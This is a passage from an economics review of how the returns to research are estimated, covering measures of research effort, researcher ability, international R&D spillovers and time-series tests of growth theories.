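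Alston and Pardey also count the output of American wheat breeders directly. Farmers began growing about 8 new varieties a year in the mid-1950s, 20 to 30 a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of breeding scientists has fluctuated around 200 since 1970 with little trend. Relative to the stock of knowledge, the number of new varieties fell until the early 1990s, stayed level until about 2000 and then rose.

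This is good evidence that breeders have not become worse at producing varieties, but weaker evidence about the value of each variety. Wheat yields rose along a roughly straight line over the century, so the average new variety now adds much less to yields than one did in the 1950s. Part of the difference arises because some varieties protect crops from new pests or suit local conditions better, which is useful but does not show up in yields.

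Alston and Pardey also cite a review of 3,426 estimates of the rate of return to agricultural research, which found that returns are as high as ever. But a rate of return compares the money value of a gain with the cost of the research, and a 1% gain is worth more when farm output is larger. Returns can therefore stay high while researchers achieve smaller percentage gains.

The two sides are closer on r than on the productivity of researchers. If research grows at a constant rate for long enough, K grows at the same rate and TFP grows b times as fast, so b has the same role as r. With Bloom and colleagues' growth rates for the whole economy, b would be 0.38, the same as the quick estimate of r. The lags matter more when research growth has recently changed, because current TFP growth then partly reflects research from decades earlier. If research effort stops growing, technology keeps improving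 at an ever slower rate in Charles Jones's model but eventually stops improving in Alston and Pardey's.

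## Measuring research effort: people, spending, equipment and talent

Estimating r also requires a data series for research effort, and the available series grow at quite different rates. Because r is roughly the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort, using an effort series that grows twice as fast halves the estimate of r.

*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) reports several measures of research input for the United States from 1968 to 2019. Hours worked in research occupations grew by 2.1% a year, R&D spending divided by researchers' wages by 2.5%, and R&D spending adjusted for inflation by 3.3%. If TFP grew by 1.5% a year (an illustrative figure), r would be 0.71, 0.61 or 0.45 respectively.

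### Headcounts and spending

A headcount needs no price adjustment, but it counts a new technician the same as the head of a laboratory and leaves out equipment. Spending covers both people and equipment and gives more weight to people with higher pay, but economists have to divide it by a wage to remove the effect of pay rises.

A general price index removes inflation but not the growth of real wages. Suppose research uses only labour, and real wages grow as fast as technology:

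1. Real spending is the number of researchers times the real wage, so it grows at g_I + g_A.
2. Dividing technology growth by this rate gives a measured r of g_A/(g_I + g_A).
3. On a balanced growth path g_A = r·g_I, so the measured r equals r/(1 + r).

A true r of 0.5 then appears as 0.33, and a true r of 3 appears as 0.75. The measured value stays below 1 however high the true value is. This is a serious problem for any study of runaway growth, because in some models the threshold for such growth is r = 1.

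A general price index is the right way to adjust research spending for inflation if research uses the same mix of goods and labour as the rest of the economy, an assumption economists call the "lab equipment" model. A dollar of constant purchasing power then buys the same research inputs every year. Research budgets pay for both people and machines, so the ideal method would divide spending on each by its own price.

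The wage used to convert spending into research effort also affects the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues note that when research spending is already large, doubling it may not buy twice as much research, because the extra money drives up prices. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by the earnings of male graduates in general. If a surge in funding raises scientists' pay relative to that of other graduates, their method counts part of the raise as extra effort and underestimates r.

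### What official statistics leave out

Many R&D figures come from firms' own reports, which have large gaps. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, point out that firms outside manufacturing report only 30% of American R&D, and that Walmart, despite its history of rapid growth, reports none. A retailer that finds a better way to stock its warehouses has produced a new idea, but the employees who found it may have no research budget. Many small firms have no research department, and much software is developed in ordinary business projects.

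Ekerdt and Wu instead use the National Survey of College Graduates, in which people report their main activity at work. They count someone as a researcher if that activity is research or development and the person works in science, engineering or a related occupation. In a third of science and engineering occupations, fewer than 40% of workers meet this test, so a count of all scientists and engineers would be much too high. But the survey covers only graduates, so it misses researchers without degrees.

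Gaps of this kind affect the estimate of r only if the share of research that the statistics cover changes over time. If the statistics missed half of all research every year, measured effort would still grow at the true rate. But if true effort grew by 3% a year, and the statistics covered half of it at first and three-quarters of it 50 years later, measured effort would grow by 3.8% a year. With TFP growth of 1.5% a year, the estimate of r would then fall from 0.50 to 0.39.

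Long series are especially prone to this error because economists have to join several sources. One of Growiec and colleagues' alternative series for R&D employment combines Jones's figures for the 1950s and 1960s, National Science Foundation data for 1968 to 1980, and Eurostat and OECD data from 1981. If two sources define a researcher differently, switching from one to the other can look like a change in research effort.

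Economists also have to decide how broad the measure should be. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field, a narrow measure often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. For some technologies, no satisfactory measure exists. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light but did not know how to build a series that covered all the relevant research, because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the decline.

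### Equipment

Researchers also depend on computers, telescopes and other equipment. If they have more of it each year, a headcount understates the growth of effort. Growiec and colleagues therefore include R&D capital, K, beside R&D labour, R:

new ideas = [η·(Γ_K·K)^((ξ−1)/ξ) + (1 − η)·(Γ_R·R)^((ξ−1)/ξ)]^(ξ/(ξ−1))

- η is the weight on capital, which they set at one third in most versions.
- Γ_K and Γ_R are the productivity of a unit of capital and of labour, and both can change over time.
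- ξ is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour when their relative price changes by 1%.

If ξ is 1, ideas depend on K^η·R^(1−η). As ξ approaches zero, research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, such as one microscope for each biologist. For any ξ below 1, hiring more researchers without buying more equipment adds less and less, and output approaches a ceiling. The function has no separate A^φ term, so any effect of existing knowledge appears in the two productivity terms. Growiec and colleagues therefore do not estimate φ or r.

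Their labour series is the hours worked by scientists, engineers, technicians, health professionals, social scientists, and mathematical and computer staff. They build the capital series by subtracting 15% depreciation from the previous year's stock and adding new R&D investment. The investment figures come from the national accounts, which value R&D largely at cost, including researchers' pay. The capital stock is therefore closer to a running total of past research spending than to an inventory of equipment, and it partly overlaps with the labour series.

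Growiec and colleagues measure new ideas by patent applications and estimate ξ at 0.7 to 0.8, significantly below 1. The productivity of research labour rose by about 1.1% a year. The productivity of capital fell until the early 1980s, rose until the 2000s and then levelled off. Overall research productivity fluctuated around a constant average. They conclude that researchers need more sophisticated equipment to find ideas, not that ideas have simply become harder to find.

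However, most of this result comes from using patents to measure output rather than from counting capital. Patent applications grew by 3.2% a year and research labour by 2.1%, so patents per researcher rose even with capital left out. When Growiec and colleagues use TFP growth as the output, ξ is about 0.6, and the productivity of research labour falls by 2.5% a year and that of capital by about 3.5%. They reply that this version tests only whether exponential growth is getting harder, and that bottlenecks may be keeping firms from adopting new technologies. But American patent counts have grown faster than productivity since about 1980, so the TFP version is the better guide to r.

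In that version, counting capital makes research productivity fall faster. Capital grew by 3.4% a year, so with a weight of one third on capital, the two inputs together grew by 2.5% a year, compared with 2.1% without capital. This lowers r from 0.71 to 0.59 if TFP grows by 1.5%. Growiec and colleagues describe R&D capital as scarce, but they compare the inputs after multiplying each by its estimated productivity, and before that adjustment capital grew faster.

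### Talent

Measuring research effort by headcount means assuming that the average ability of researchers stays the same over time. Ekerdt and Wu argue that this assumption is wrong for the United States, because a growing research workforce has to draw in people who would once have done other jobs. If the ablest people were already researchers, the newcomers lower the average.

The share of the American labour force working as researchers rose from 0.6% in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. The expansion of college education explains this rise, as the share of workers with degrees grew from about 10% to 37%, while the share of graduates doing research fell from 5.6% to 3.7%.

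Ability is not directly observable, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay in four steps:

1. They use the graduate survey to find the share of researchers in each occupation, and apply these shares to census data back to 1960. This gives the number of researchers and the spread of their pay.
2. They build a model in which each person has a general ability for graduate work, a specific ability for research and another for other graduate jobs. People choose whether to go to college and which job to take.
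3. They adjust the spread of these abilities until the model closely matches the employment shares, the widening gaps in graduates' pay, and the pay of people who move into or out of research.
4. They compare the average ability of the model's researchers in 1960 and 2017.

People who switched between research and other jobs are informative because they were probably close to choosing the other kind of work in the first place. Before switching, those who left research earned about 8% less than researchers who stayed, and those who entered it earned nearly 20% more than graduates who stayed in other jobs. Ekerdt and Wu infer that people on the borderline are less able than the average researcher but more able than the average graduate in other work.

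*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* estimates that researchers' average ability fell by 48.9% between 1960 and 2017, or about 1.2% a year. It puts headcount growth at about 2.6% a year, so effective effort grew by only 1.4%. With TFP growth of 1.5%, adjusting for ability raises φ from −0.72 to 0.07. If λ is 1, r rises from 0.58 to about 1.1. Falling ability would then explain about 45% of the decline in research productivity per head. The paper's latest abstract, which extends the data to 2021, gives a similar result: ability fell by half, so research productivity declined half as much as earlier work had found.

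The effect on r depends heavily on how fast the headcount grew. Ekerdt and Wu also report that the number of researchers rose more than sixfold after 1960, or just over 3% a year, not 2.6%. At that rate, the correction would raise r from 0.48 to 0.77, an increase of 60% instead of 85%. In Bloom and colleagues' data, effort grows by 4.3% a year from the 1930s. If ability had fallen by 1.2% a year throughout that period, r would rise only from 0.32 to about 0.42, close to the 0.40 that Bloom and colleagues got from a rough correction of 1 percentage point.

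### Why dividing by wages does not solve the problem

Dividing research spending by the average wage does not correct for differences in talent. Less able researchers earn less and so add less to spending, but they also lower the average wage. Suppose 100 researchers earn $100,000 each. The workforce then grows to 200, average ability falls by a quarter, and pay for a given level of ability stays the same. Average pay falls to $75,000, and total spending rises from $10 million to $15 million. Effective effort has risen by 50%, but dividing $15 million by $75,000 gives 200 researchers, which is the headcount.

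The right divisor is the pay of someone of constant ability, still $100,000 in this example, rather than the average graduate pay that Bloom and colleagues use.

Ekerdt and Wu separate falling ability from duplication, although both reduce what an extra researcher adds. In their model, average ability falls only while the share of people in research is changing. Duplication depends on the number of researchers, so it continues as long as the population grows. Long-run forecasts should therefore leave out the past fall in ability. With population growth of 1% a year, doing so raises their forecast of growth in income per person from 0.58% to 1.08%.

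### How strong is the evidence for declining ability?

In a July 2026 supplement, Ekerdt and Wu put the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021, and the result barely changes when they adjust pay for gender and race. For evidence that does not depend on pay, they also compare scores on a US military aptitude test in two groups of young Americans, one surveyed from 1979 and the other from 1997. Among those who became scientists and engineers, scores were lower and more spread out in the later group, but other workers showed no such change.

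Patent data show a similar pattern. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations, adjusted for patent year, than those who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that lower ability may not be the cause. The later inventors had slightly less experience on average, and experience may have become less valuable because each generation has more existing knowledge to master.

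The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that the whole rise in pay inequality among graduates comes from a wider range of ability. Pay gaps could also have grown because employers began to pay more for the same differences in ability. Based on the supplement's sensitivity figures, the estimated fall in ability would be about 15% smaller if a tenth of the rise in inequality had another cause. However, the model's results for college education agree with earlier work. In the model, graduates' pay advantage would have been about 32% higher if their average ability had not fallen between 1960 and 2000, compared with around 30% in a study by Carneiro and Lee.

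Immigration may also have offset some of the decline. For 1970 to 2021, the estimated decline is 37.6% if immigrants and people born in the United States have the same average ability, and 31.7% if every difference between the two groups in pay and career choice reflects ability. The second assumption implies that immigrants' average research ability was 85% higher in 2021. Ekerdt and Wu consider this implausible, so they treat 31.7% as a bound at best.

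### Differences in productivity between scientists

Pay may also understate how much researchers differ, as Guzey and colleagues objected. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey in which professors at about 150 American institutions stated how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administrative work. The median professor would pay 10 cents for an extra dollar of funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. Professors who expect to achieve more with extra money or time should be willing to pay more for it, so their answers can be used to infer how productive they believe they are.

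Within broad fields, professors at the 90th percentile were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th. Within narrower fields, and after adjusting for other differences, the ratio was about 29. Bertolotti and colleagues regard these figures as plausible upper bounds because they come from hypothetical choices and because resources the survey did not measure would make some professors look more productive than they are.

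Researchers' pay varies much less. Ekerdt and Wu's figures imply that researchers at the 90th percentile earned about five times as much as those at the 10th in 2017, if the logarithm of pay follows a bell curve. This comparison is between two different groups, but the difference in variation is large enough to suggest that a method based on pay could miss much of a fall in ability. If the true fall were 2.4% a year instead of 1.2%, effective effort would have grown by only 0.2% a year, and r would be 7.5, mostly because calculating it would involve dividing by a number close to zero.

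However, wide differences in researchers' productivity lower the average as the workforce grows only if newcomers are less productive than existing researchers. Bertolotti and colleagues suspect that science is not very good at selecting the most productive people, in which case adding researchers would lower the average less. They also estimate that redistributing existing funding and time among professors could raise scientific output by about 160%. Research output can therefore change with how well institutions allocate resources, even when measured effort stays the same.

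### One growth rate and three values of r

The table divides the same illustrative TFP growth of 1.5% a year by three measures of American research effort. The headcount and talent figures come from Ekerdt and Wu and cover 1960 to 2017. The capital growth of 3.4% is Growiec and colleagues' estimate for 1968 to 2019, and capital's weight of one third is an assumption.

| Measure of effort | Calculation | Yearly growth of effort | r |
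|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | – | 2.6% | 0.58 |
| Headcount adjusted for talent | 2.6 − 1.2 | 1.4% | 1.07 |
| Headcount with capital | ⅔ × 2.6 + ⅓ × 3.4 | 2.9% | 0.52 |

Making both adjustments gives effort growth of 2.1% and an r of 0.73.

Each of these values applies only to the kind of input used to estimate it. The 1.07 is the return to doubling the number of researchers with their average ability unchanged. The headcount figure of 0.58 fits a forecast in which average ability keeps falling as it did after 1960. The 0.52 applies when researchers and capital both double. If only the number of researchers doubled, the return would be about two-thirds of that, or 0.35, and slightly less if ξ is below 1.

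## Choosing whose researchers to count

Bloom and colleagues, like many economists who estimate r for the United States, compare American technology growth with American research alone. But American firms also use ideas from Japanese and German laboratories. Economists call the benefit one country gets from another's research an international knowledge spillover. If these spillovers are large, American TFP depends on research in several countries, and the effort series should include all of them.

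Leaving out foreign researchers does not affect the estimate of r if their number grows as fast as the number of American researchers. If it grows faster, the American series understates the growth of effort and the estimate of r is too high. The size of the error depends on how much foreign research contributes to American technology and how much faster the number of foreign researchers has grown.

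### How much growth comes from research abroad

The best-known test dates from 1995, when Coe and Helpman studied 22 countries over the years 1971 to 1990. Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister (2008), in *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions*, describe the method and repeat it with newer data. For each country, Coe and Helpman added up past business R&D to get a domestic R&D stock. They then averaged the stocks of its trading partners to get a foreign one, giving more weight to partners from which the country imported more. In its simplest form, their equation is

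ln TFP = constant + a·ln(domestic R&D stock) + b·ln(foreign R&D stock)

where a and b are elasticities, the percentage changes in TFP when one of the stocks rises by 1%.

*International Technology Diffusion* (Keller 2004), a survey of this research, reports a domestic elasticity of about 0.23 and a foreign one of 0.06 for the G7, the seven largest rich economies. For smaller countries the figures were 0.08 and 0.12. Foreign research therefore accounted for about a fifth of the combined effect in large economies and three-fifths in small ones. These figures come from a version of the equation in which foreign research matters more to countries that import more, as small countries usually do.

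Coe and colleagues extended the data to 24 countries and to 2004. In the simplest version of the equation, the domestic elasticity stayed at about 0.10, while the foreign one rose from 0.09 to 0.21. Adding average years of schooling reduced the domestic elasticity to 0.07 and the foreign one to 0.12.

Other economists have questioned these results. Keller replaced the real import shares with random ones and got an equally good fit, so the 1995 results are weak evidence that ideas travel with imported goods. Coe and Hoffmaister replied that the random shares amounted to a simple average of all partners. When Kao and colleagues re-examined the results in 1999, the foreign effect was not significant under their preferred statistical method. Luintel and Khan (2004), in *Are International R&D Spillovers Costly for the United States?*, found that the elasticities of ten rich countries differed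 too much for a single average to be meaningful. In their estimates, the United States appeared to lose from spillovers overall. An average over 24 countries is therefore a poor guide to how much the United States gains from foreign research.

In *International technology diffusion* (1999), Eaton and Kortum estimated each country's contribution with a model of the world economy. In the model, researchers produce ideas of varying quality, each idea reaches other countries after a delay, and firms adopt it if it is better than what they already use. They found that foreign research is about two-thirds as potent as domestic research, and that the United States and Japan together drive at least two-thirds of growth in every country they studied.

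Keller reports their estimates that a country's own research accounts for about 60% of productivity growth in the United States, 35% in Japan, and between 11% and 16% in Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The model's diffusion rates imply that an idea takes about 11 years on average to reach another country. Keller warns that readers cannot easily tell which of the model's many assumptions produce these results. But if the 60% is roughly right, counting only American researchers leaves out the source of about 40% of American productivity growth.

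Keller's own work suggests that ideas spread less easily. In a 2002 study of industries in nine rich, mostly smaller countries, Keller multiplied the R&D of each large economy by e^(−δD), where D is its distance from the country studied and δ is estimated from the data. The benefit halved with every 1,200 kilometres. At 6,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from New York to Paris, about 3% would remain, far below Eaton and Kortum's two-thirds. But distance mattered much less in the early 1990s than in the late 1970s, and Keller acknowledges that economists do not yet know why it matters. It could reflect the cost of trade, or the need to teach some skills face to face.

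Keller concludes that no single global pool of technology exists, even though foreign technology accounts for 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries. For the United States, this evidence supports counting foreign research but does not establish how much weight to give it.

### Why comparisons between countries can miss the effect

Spillovers also make it hard to estimate the returns to research from a panel, a dataset that follows several countries over time. Suppose all countries share one stock of ideas, r is 0.3, and one country employs a tenth of the world's researchers. If that country doubles its research, world effort rises by 10% and technology by 2.9%, compared with 23% if the whole world doubled its effort. Because the 2.9% gain reaches every country, an economist who compares the country with its neighbours sees no difference in technology and could conclude that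 research has no effect.

The opposite error is also possible. If research grows in all countries at the same time, an economist who leaves foreign research out of the equation will attribute ideas from abroad to domestic research.

Bottazzi and Peri (2005), in *The International Dynamics of R&D and Innovation*, a working paper that they published in a journal in 2007, include both sources of knowledge. They use patents, weighted by citations, to measure the stock of knowledge that each of 15 rich countries produced between 1973 and 1999. Their long-run equation is

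ln A_i = μ·ln R_i + γ·ln A_world + controls

where A_i is knowledge produced in country i, R_i is the number of people working in R&D there, and A_world is knowledge produced in all the other countries.

The coefficient μ is the return to one country's research when knowledge elsewhere stays fixed. If every country raised its research by 1%, knowledge elsewhere would rise too. Each country's knowledge would then rise by x percent, where x = μ + γ·x, so x = μ/(1 − γ). The table applies this formula to three of their estimates.

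| Controls | μ | γ | Effect of a 1% rise in research everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent differences between countries | 0.79 | 0.56 | 1.80% |
| The same, plus changes common to all countries in a year | 0.74 | 0.28 | 1.02% |
| Permanent differences, plus a separate time trend for each country | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.36% |

In the first row, research everywhere has more than twice the effect of domestic research alone. The controls in the other rows help avoid mistaking an unrelated trend for an effect of research. They can also remove part of the real effect, because knowledge that reaches every country at once looks like a common yearly change, and steady growth in research looks like a time trend. The estimates are based on patents, so none of them can serve as an r for TFP.

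Bottazzi and Peri also simulated a surge in American R&D employment. It raised knowledge in other countries, with the largest effect after five to ten years, whereas a similar surge in Ireland had almost no effect abroad. Bottasso and colleagues re-estimated the main results in 2014 with a method that allows for shocks shared between countries, and the results held up. Spillovers played a larger role in the new estimates, according to FORRT's *The International Dynamics of R&D and Innovation*, an entry in a database of replications.

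A small coefficient on domestic research can mean either that research achieves little or that its benefits spread widely. This ambiguity also affects the country panels that economists use to test growth theories.

### Jones's estimate from five economies

In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Charles Jones avoids the problem by relating American technology to the combined research of several countries. In this model, every country can immediately use ideas from anywhere, but only countries close to the technological frontier produce them. Jones counts scientists and engineers doing R&D in the G-5: France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. These countries did most of the world's research, and data for other countries were scarce before the 1980s. Jones also assumes that researchers are equally productive in all five countries and in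 every year.

Between 1950 and 1993, American technology grew by 1.46% a year and the number of G-5 researchers by 4.83%, so the quick estimate of r is 1.46/4.83 = 0.30. Jones measures labour-augmenting technology, and multiplying this estimate by labour's share of income (about two-thirds) gives an r of 0.20 for Hicks-neutral technology. The comparable figure from Bloom and colleagues' American data is 0.32.

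The quick estimate assumes balanced growth, but American technology growth slowed over the period. In Jones's data it fell from about 2.1% a year in 1950–1970 to 0.8% in 1973–1993. If the growth rate itself shrinks by a fraction s each year, the law of motion gives

r = g_A/(g_I + s/λ)

With s at 3.5% a year, r is 0.18 if λ is 1, 0.12 if λ is 0.5, and 0.08 if λ is 0.25. Jones's regressions give almost the same values of 0.178, 0.123 and 0.076. The estimate is lower because even rapidly growing effort did not keep technology growth steady. A smaller λ lowers it further because technology then responds more slowly to effort, so growth still has further to fall.

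Jones considers values of r from 0.05 to 0.33 plausible. The upper end is appropriate if the slowdown is an error in the productivity figures, and the lower end if the slowdown is real and λ is about 0.25. Uncertainty about λ and the slowdown therefore affects the estimate of r more than the choice of countries does.

Jones also uses the model to divide up growth in American output per hour, which averaged 2.0% a year. With an r of 0.27, the rising share of G-5 workers in research contributed 0.97 percentage points, better education 0.63, and growth of the G-5 workforce 0.32. Only the contribution from workforce growth can continue indefinitely.

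### Comparing pools of researchers

An economist can choose between at least four groups of countries.

| Pool | In its favour | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Data go back furthest and match the TFP series | Leaves out foreign sources of American growth |
| Leading economies, such as the G-5 | They did most frontier research in the twentieth century | Leaves out newer research countries such as South Korea and China |
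| OECD members | Comparable R&D spending figures since about 1965 | New members can make research appear to jump |
| World, including China | Covers every possible source of ideas | Counts research that helps a country catch up as if it advanced the frontier |

For the twentieth century, counting the whole world instead of only rich countries has a limited effect when effort is measured by spending. Keller notes that the G7 accounted for about 84% of world R&D spending in 1995. Even if other countries had done no research in 1965, including them would raise the growth of effort between 1965 and 1995 by only about 0.6 percentage points a year.

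The choice between the United States and a wider group of countries can matter more. The next table uses researcher counts from Jones (2000), *Data Appendix for "Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas"*. It starts in 1965 because Jones had no earlier counts for the other four countries and assumed that their research intensity relative to America's was the same in 1950 as in 1965. Every row uses the 1.0% annual growth rate of American labour-augmenting technology between 1965 and 1993.

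| Pool | Researchers in 1965 | Researchers in 1993 | Yearly growth | r, labour-augmenting | r, Hicks-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 518,500 | 962,700 | 2.2% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| United States and Japan | 640,000 | 1,489,200 | 3.0% | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| G-5 | 810,200 | 2,004,900 | 3.2% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| G-5, with foreign researchers given two-thirds weight | 713,000 | 1,657,500 | 3.0% | 0.33 | 0.22 |

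Counting researchers across the G-5 instead of only in the United States lowers r by about a third. Most of the change comes from Japan, where the number of researchers more than quadrupled while the American number nearly doubled.

The weight on foreign research makes little difference as long as it stays constant. Eaton and Kortum's two-thirds gives nearly the same result as full weight, and even a weight of one-third gives an r of 0.37. But if better communications had raised the weight from one-third in 1965 to two-thirds in 1993, effective effort would have grown by 3.5% a year and r would be 0.28. Keller's finding that distance has become less important suggests that the weight did rise.

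The gap between the pools also depends on the starting year. Defence and space programmes had expanded American research by the mid-1960s, and the number of American researchers then fell from 560,000 in 1967 to 513,100 in 1972. If the comparison starts in 1972, effort grows by 3.0% a year in the United States and 3.4% in the G-5. The values of r are then 0.29 and 0.25, a difference of only 12%. Corrections of 12% to 32% would lower Bloom and colleagues' 0.32 to between 0.28 and 0.22, but this is only a rough guide because their data cover 1930 to 2015 and measure effort by spending.

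A growth forecast must apply each r to the pool of researchers used to estimate it. Suppose the United States alone had doubled its number of researchers in 1993, when it employed 48% of those in the G-5. With the American r of 0.45, technology would eventually be 37% higher. But total G-5 research effort would rise by only 48%, and with the G-5 r of 0.31, technology would eventually be 13% higher. If ideas flow freely among the five countries, 13% is the right figure, and 37% is too high because some of the growth used to estimate the American r came from the work of foreign researchers.

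### Chinese research and the frontier

Research in China has grown much faster than in the older leading economies since the 1990s, so an estimate for recent decades depends on how much of that research adds to frontier technology. A Chinese firm that develops a better battery than any competitor creates technology that other countries can learn from. If the firm instead spends the same money learning to make a battery that Japanese firms already sell, Chinese productivity rises but frontier technology does not advance.

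Official statistics cannot fully separate innovation from imitation and adoption, and the same laboratory can do both kinds of work. Under the OECD's definition, R&D is mainly work on innovation, not imitation or adoption, which is a reason to count Chinese R&D in full. But firms also need research skills to understand other people's technology. Keller describes a study of twelve rich countries in which Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen found that industries behind the world leader caught up faster if they did more R&D.

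South Korea shows how large the catch-up component can be. In Coe and colleagues' data, Korean TFP rose by a factor of 3.4 between 1971 and 2004 while American TFP rose by a factor of 1.3. Korea's business R&D stock grew several thousandfold from almost nothing. Much of the Korean TFP gain probably came from technology that already existed elsewhere, so dividing Korean TFP growth by Korean research growth would not give the frontier's r.

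Bottazzi and Peri found a similar difference between leaders and followers. In the eight non-G7 countries in their sample, a 1% increase in G7 knowledge was associated with about 0.75% more domestic knowledge. The estimated effect of those eight countries' knowledge on the G7 was negative, which Bottazzi and Peri find puzzling. This is a reason to give followers' research a low weight. But the data end in 1999 and do not include China, and the eight countries were small enough that a real contribution could have been hard to detect. Once a large country has reached the frontier in many industries, its research should affect other countries much as American research did.

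Chinese productivity figures are not much help in choosing the weight. The two estimates that Erdil and colleagues compared disagree widely, and even an accurate figure would include catch-up growth. A better test would be whether productivity in other countries rises after Chinese research increases, particularly in industries where Chinese firms lead.

A hypothetical example shows how much the weight matters. Suppose that over 20 years the number of researchers in the leading economies grows by 3% a year. A newcomer starts with a fifth as many researchers and increases their number by 8% a year. Frontier technology grows by 1% a year.

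| Weight on the newcomer's researchers | Yearly growth of effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 3.0% | 0.33 |
| One quarter throughout | 3.4% | 0.30 |
| 1 throughout | 4.2% | 0.24 |
| Rising from 0 to 1 | 5.2% | 0.19 |

The last row gives the lowest r because effort grows both as the newcomer hires more researchers and as a larger share of them work at the frontier. The technology series alone cannot show which row is correct. Slow frontier growth during a boom in Chinese research could mean that returns to research are low, or that most of the new researchers were still catching up. If they were catching up, a later move into frontier work would speed up the growth of effective effort while it lasted, even if China hired no more researchers.

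## Testing whether the model fits the time series

Every value of r in the previous sections assumes that φ is below 1. If φ is 1, as in Romer's model and in Schumpeterian theory, r has no finite value. Since the mid-1990s, economists have used yearly data on TFP and research effort to choose between the theories, but they still disagree.

### Jones's test of φ = 1

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, starts from the observation that American growth was steady. An economist in 1929 who fitted a constant growth rate to GDP per person since 1880 and extended it to 1987 would have overestimated the 1987 level by only about 5%. Jones reasoned that anything with a lasting effect on the growth rate must have changed little over that century, unless other changes happened to cancel its effect.

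The number of scientists and engineers doing R&D in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, and in Japan from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. If φ and λ are both 1, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so American TFP growth should have risen about fivefold. It did not rise, and in France and Japan it fell. Pooling the countries does not improve the fit, because research effort grew in each of them. Jones dismisses as ad hoc the defense of Romer's model that some outside force made research less productive at just the rate needed to offset the extra researchers.

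The test is decisive only if λ is not too small. With φ = 1 and λ = 0.1, a fivefold rise in effort would raise TFP growth by 17%, for example from 1.5% to 1.76% a year, which is too small a change to detect in yearly data. Jones finds that growth in GDP per person before 1929 and after 1950 differs by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.69 to +1.88 points, which includes a doubling of the growth rate. However, keeping φ = 1 by assuming such a small λ implies that doubling research effort would raise growth by only 7%.

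### The Schumpeterian reply

Schumpeterian theorists accept Jones's evidence against Romer's model but keep φ at 1, because in their theory a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products. With Q as the number of products, the law of motion becomes

(dA/dt)/A = θ·A^(−β)·(I/Q)^λ

where Q grows in proportion to L^κ, L is the size of the workforce and κ measures how fast products multiply. The theories differ in their values of φ and κ. Each also implies that some quantity must be stable whenever TFP growth is stable.

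| Theory | φ | κ | What must be stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer's model | 1 | 0 | Research effort, I |
| Schumpeterian | 1 | 1 | Research intensity, I/L |
| Semi-endogenous | Below 1 | 0 | Technology relative to I^r |
| Hybrid | Below 1 | Between 0 and 1 | Technology relative to (I/L^κ)^r |

Research intensity can mean the share of workers who do research or the share of GDP that goes to R&D. In both the hybrid and semi-endogenous cases, growth would eventually fade if the population stopped growing.

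The best-known empirical defence of the Schumpeterian view is Ha and Howitt's *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (2006; journal version 2007). They use Jones's method to argue against semi-endogenous theory. Between 1950 and 2000, the growth rate of the number of researchers fell by more than two-thirds, both in the G-5 countries and in the United States alone, while American TFP growth had no significant trend. The share of American GDP spent on R&D stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% every year from 1957 to 2000.

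The timing of changes in TFP growth also fits semi-endogenous theory poorly. The theory predicts that if the growth of research effort keeps falling, TFP growth will either fall throughout or rise for a while and then fall. In Ha and Howitt's smoothed series, TFP growth instead fell until about 1975 and then rose until 2000.

### Unit roots and cointegration

Trends like these can mislead, so economists use formal tests. Suppose a series follows the rule

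x_t = c + ρ·x_(t−1) + shock

where x_t is its value in year t. If ρ is 0.8, only 11% of a shock remains after ten years, and the series keeps returning to its average. Economists call such a series stationary. If ρ is exactly 1, shocks never fade and the series has no fixed level to return to. It then has a unit root, and so does the logarithm of TFP in most studies. The growth rate of TFP is usually stationary.

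Two unrelated series with unit roots can seem closely related because both wander or trend for long periods. Economists call this a spurious regression. If the series have a real long-run relationship, they are cointegrated, meaning that some combination of them is stationary even though neither is stationary alone. For example, the price of wheat in each of two neighbouring towns may wander without limit, but traders keep the gap between the prices small.

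Taking logarithms of the law of motion puts the growth rate on the left and λ·ln(I/Q) − β·ln A on the right. Since the growth rate is stationary, the right side must be stationary too, and this can be tested under each theory. Under Schumpeterian theory, β is zero, so research intensity must be stationary. Under semi-endogenous theory, ln A and ln I must be cointegrated, and ln A − r·ln I is the stationary combination. Estimating that combination gives a value of r.

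### Is research intensity stable?

Ha and Howitt test seven measures of research intensity and reject a unit root in all of them at the 5% level, as Schumpeterian theory requires. But several also have a clear upward trend. The number of American researchers, for example, grew by an average of 4.2% a year between 1950 and 2000, much faster than employment. Only two measures, both based on spending, have no significant trend.

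Herzer shows how a rising series can pass the test. In the usual test, the economist regresses each year's change in a series on its previous level and on a few earlier changes, called lags. With too few lags, short-run patterns can look like a return to the average. In the data that Jones used in 2002, the share of American workers doing research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. This share tests as stationary with one lag, which the standard rules select, but not with four, which another rule selects.

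Herzer uses OECD counts of researchers from 1981 to 2014 and cannot reject a unit root in research intensity for the United States or for a panel of 19 other rich countries. Research intensity rose in all 20 countries, while TFP growth showed no lasting increase in any of them. This contrast is more persuasive than the test statistics, which change with the number of lags.

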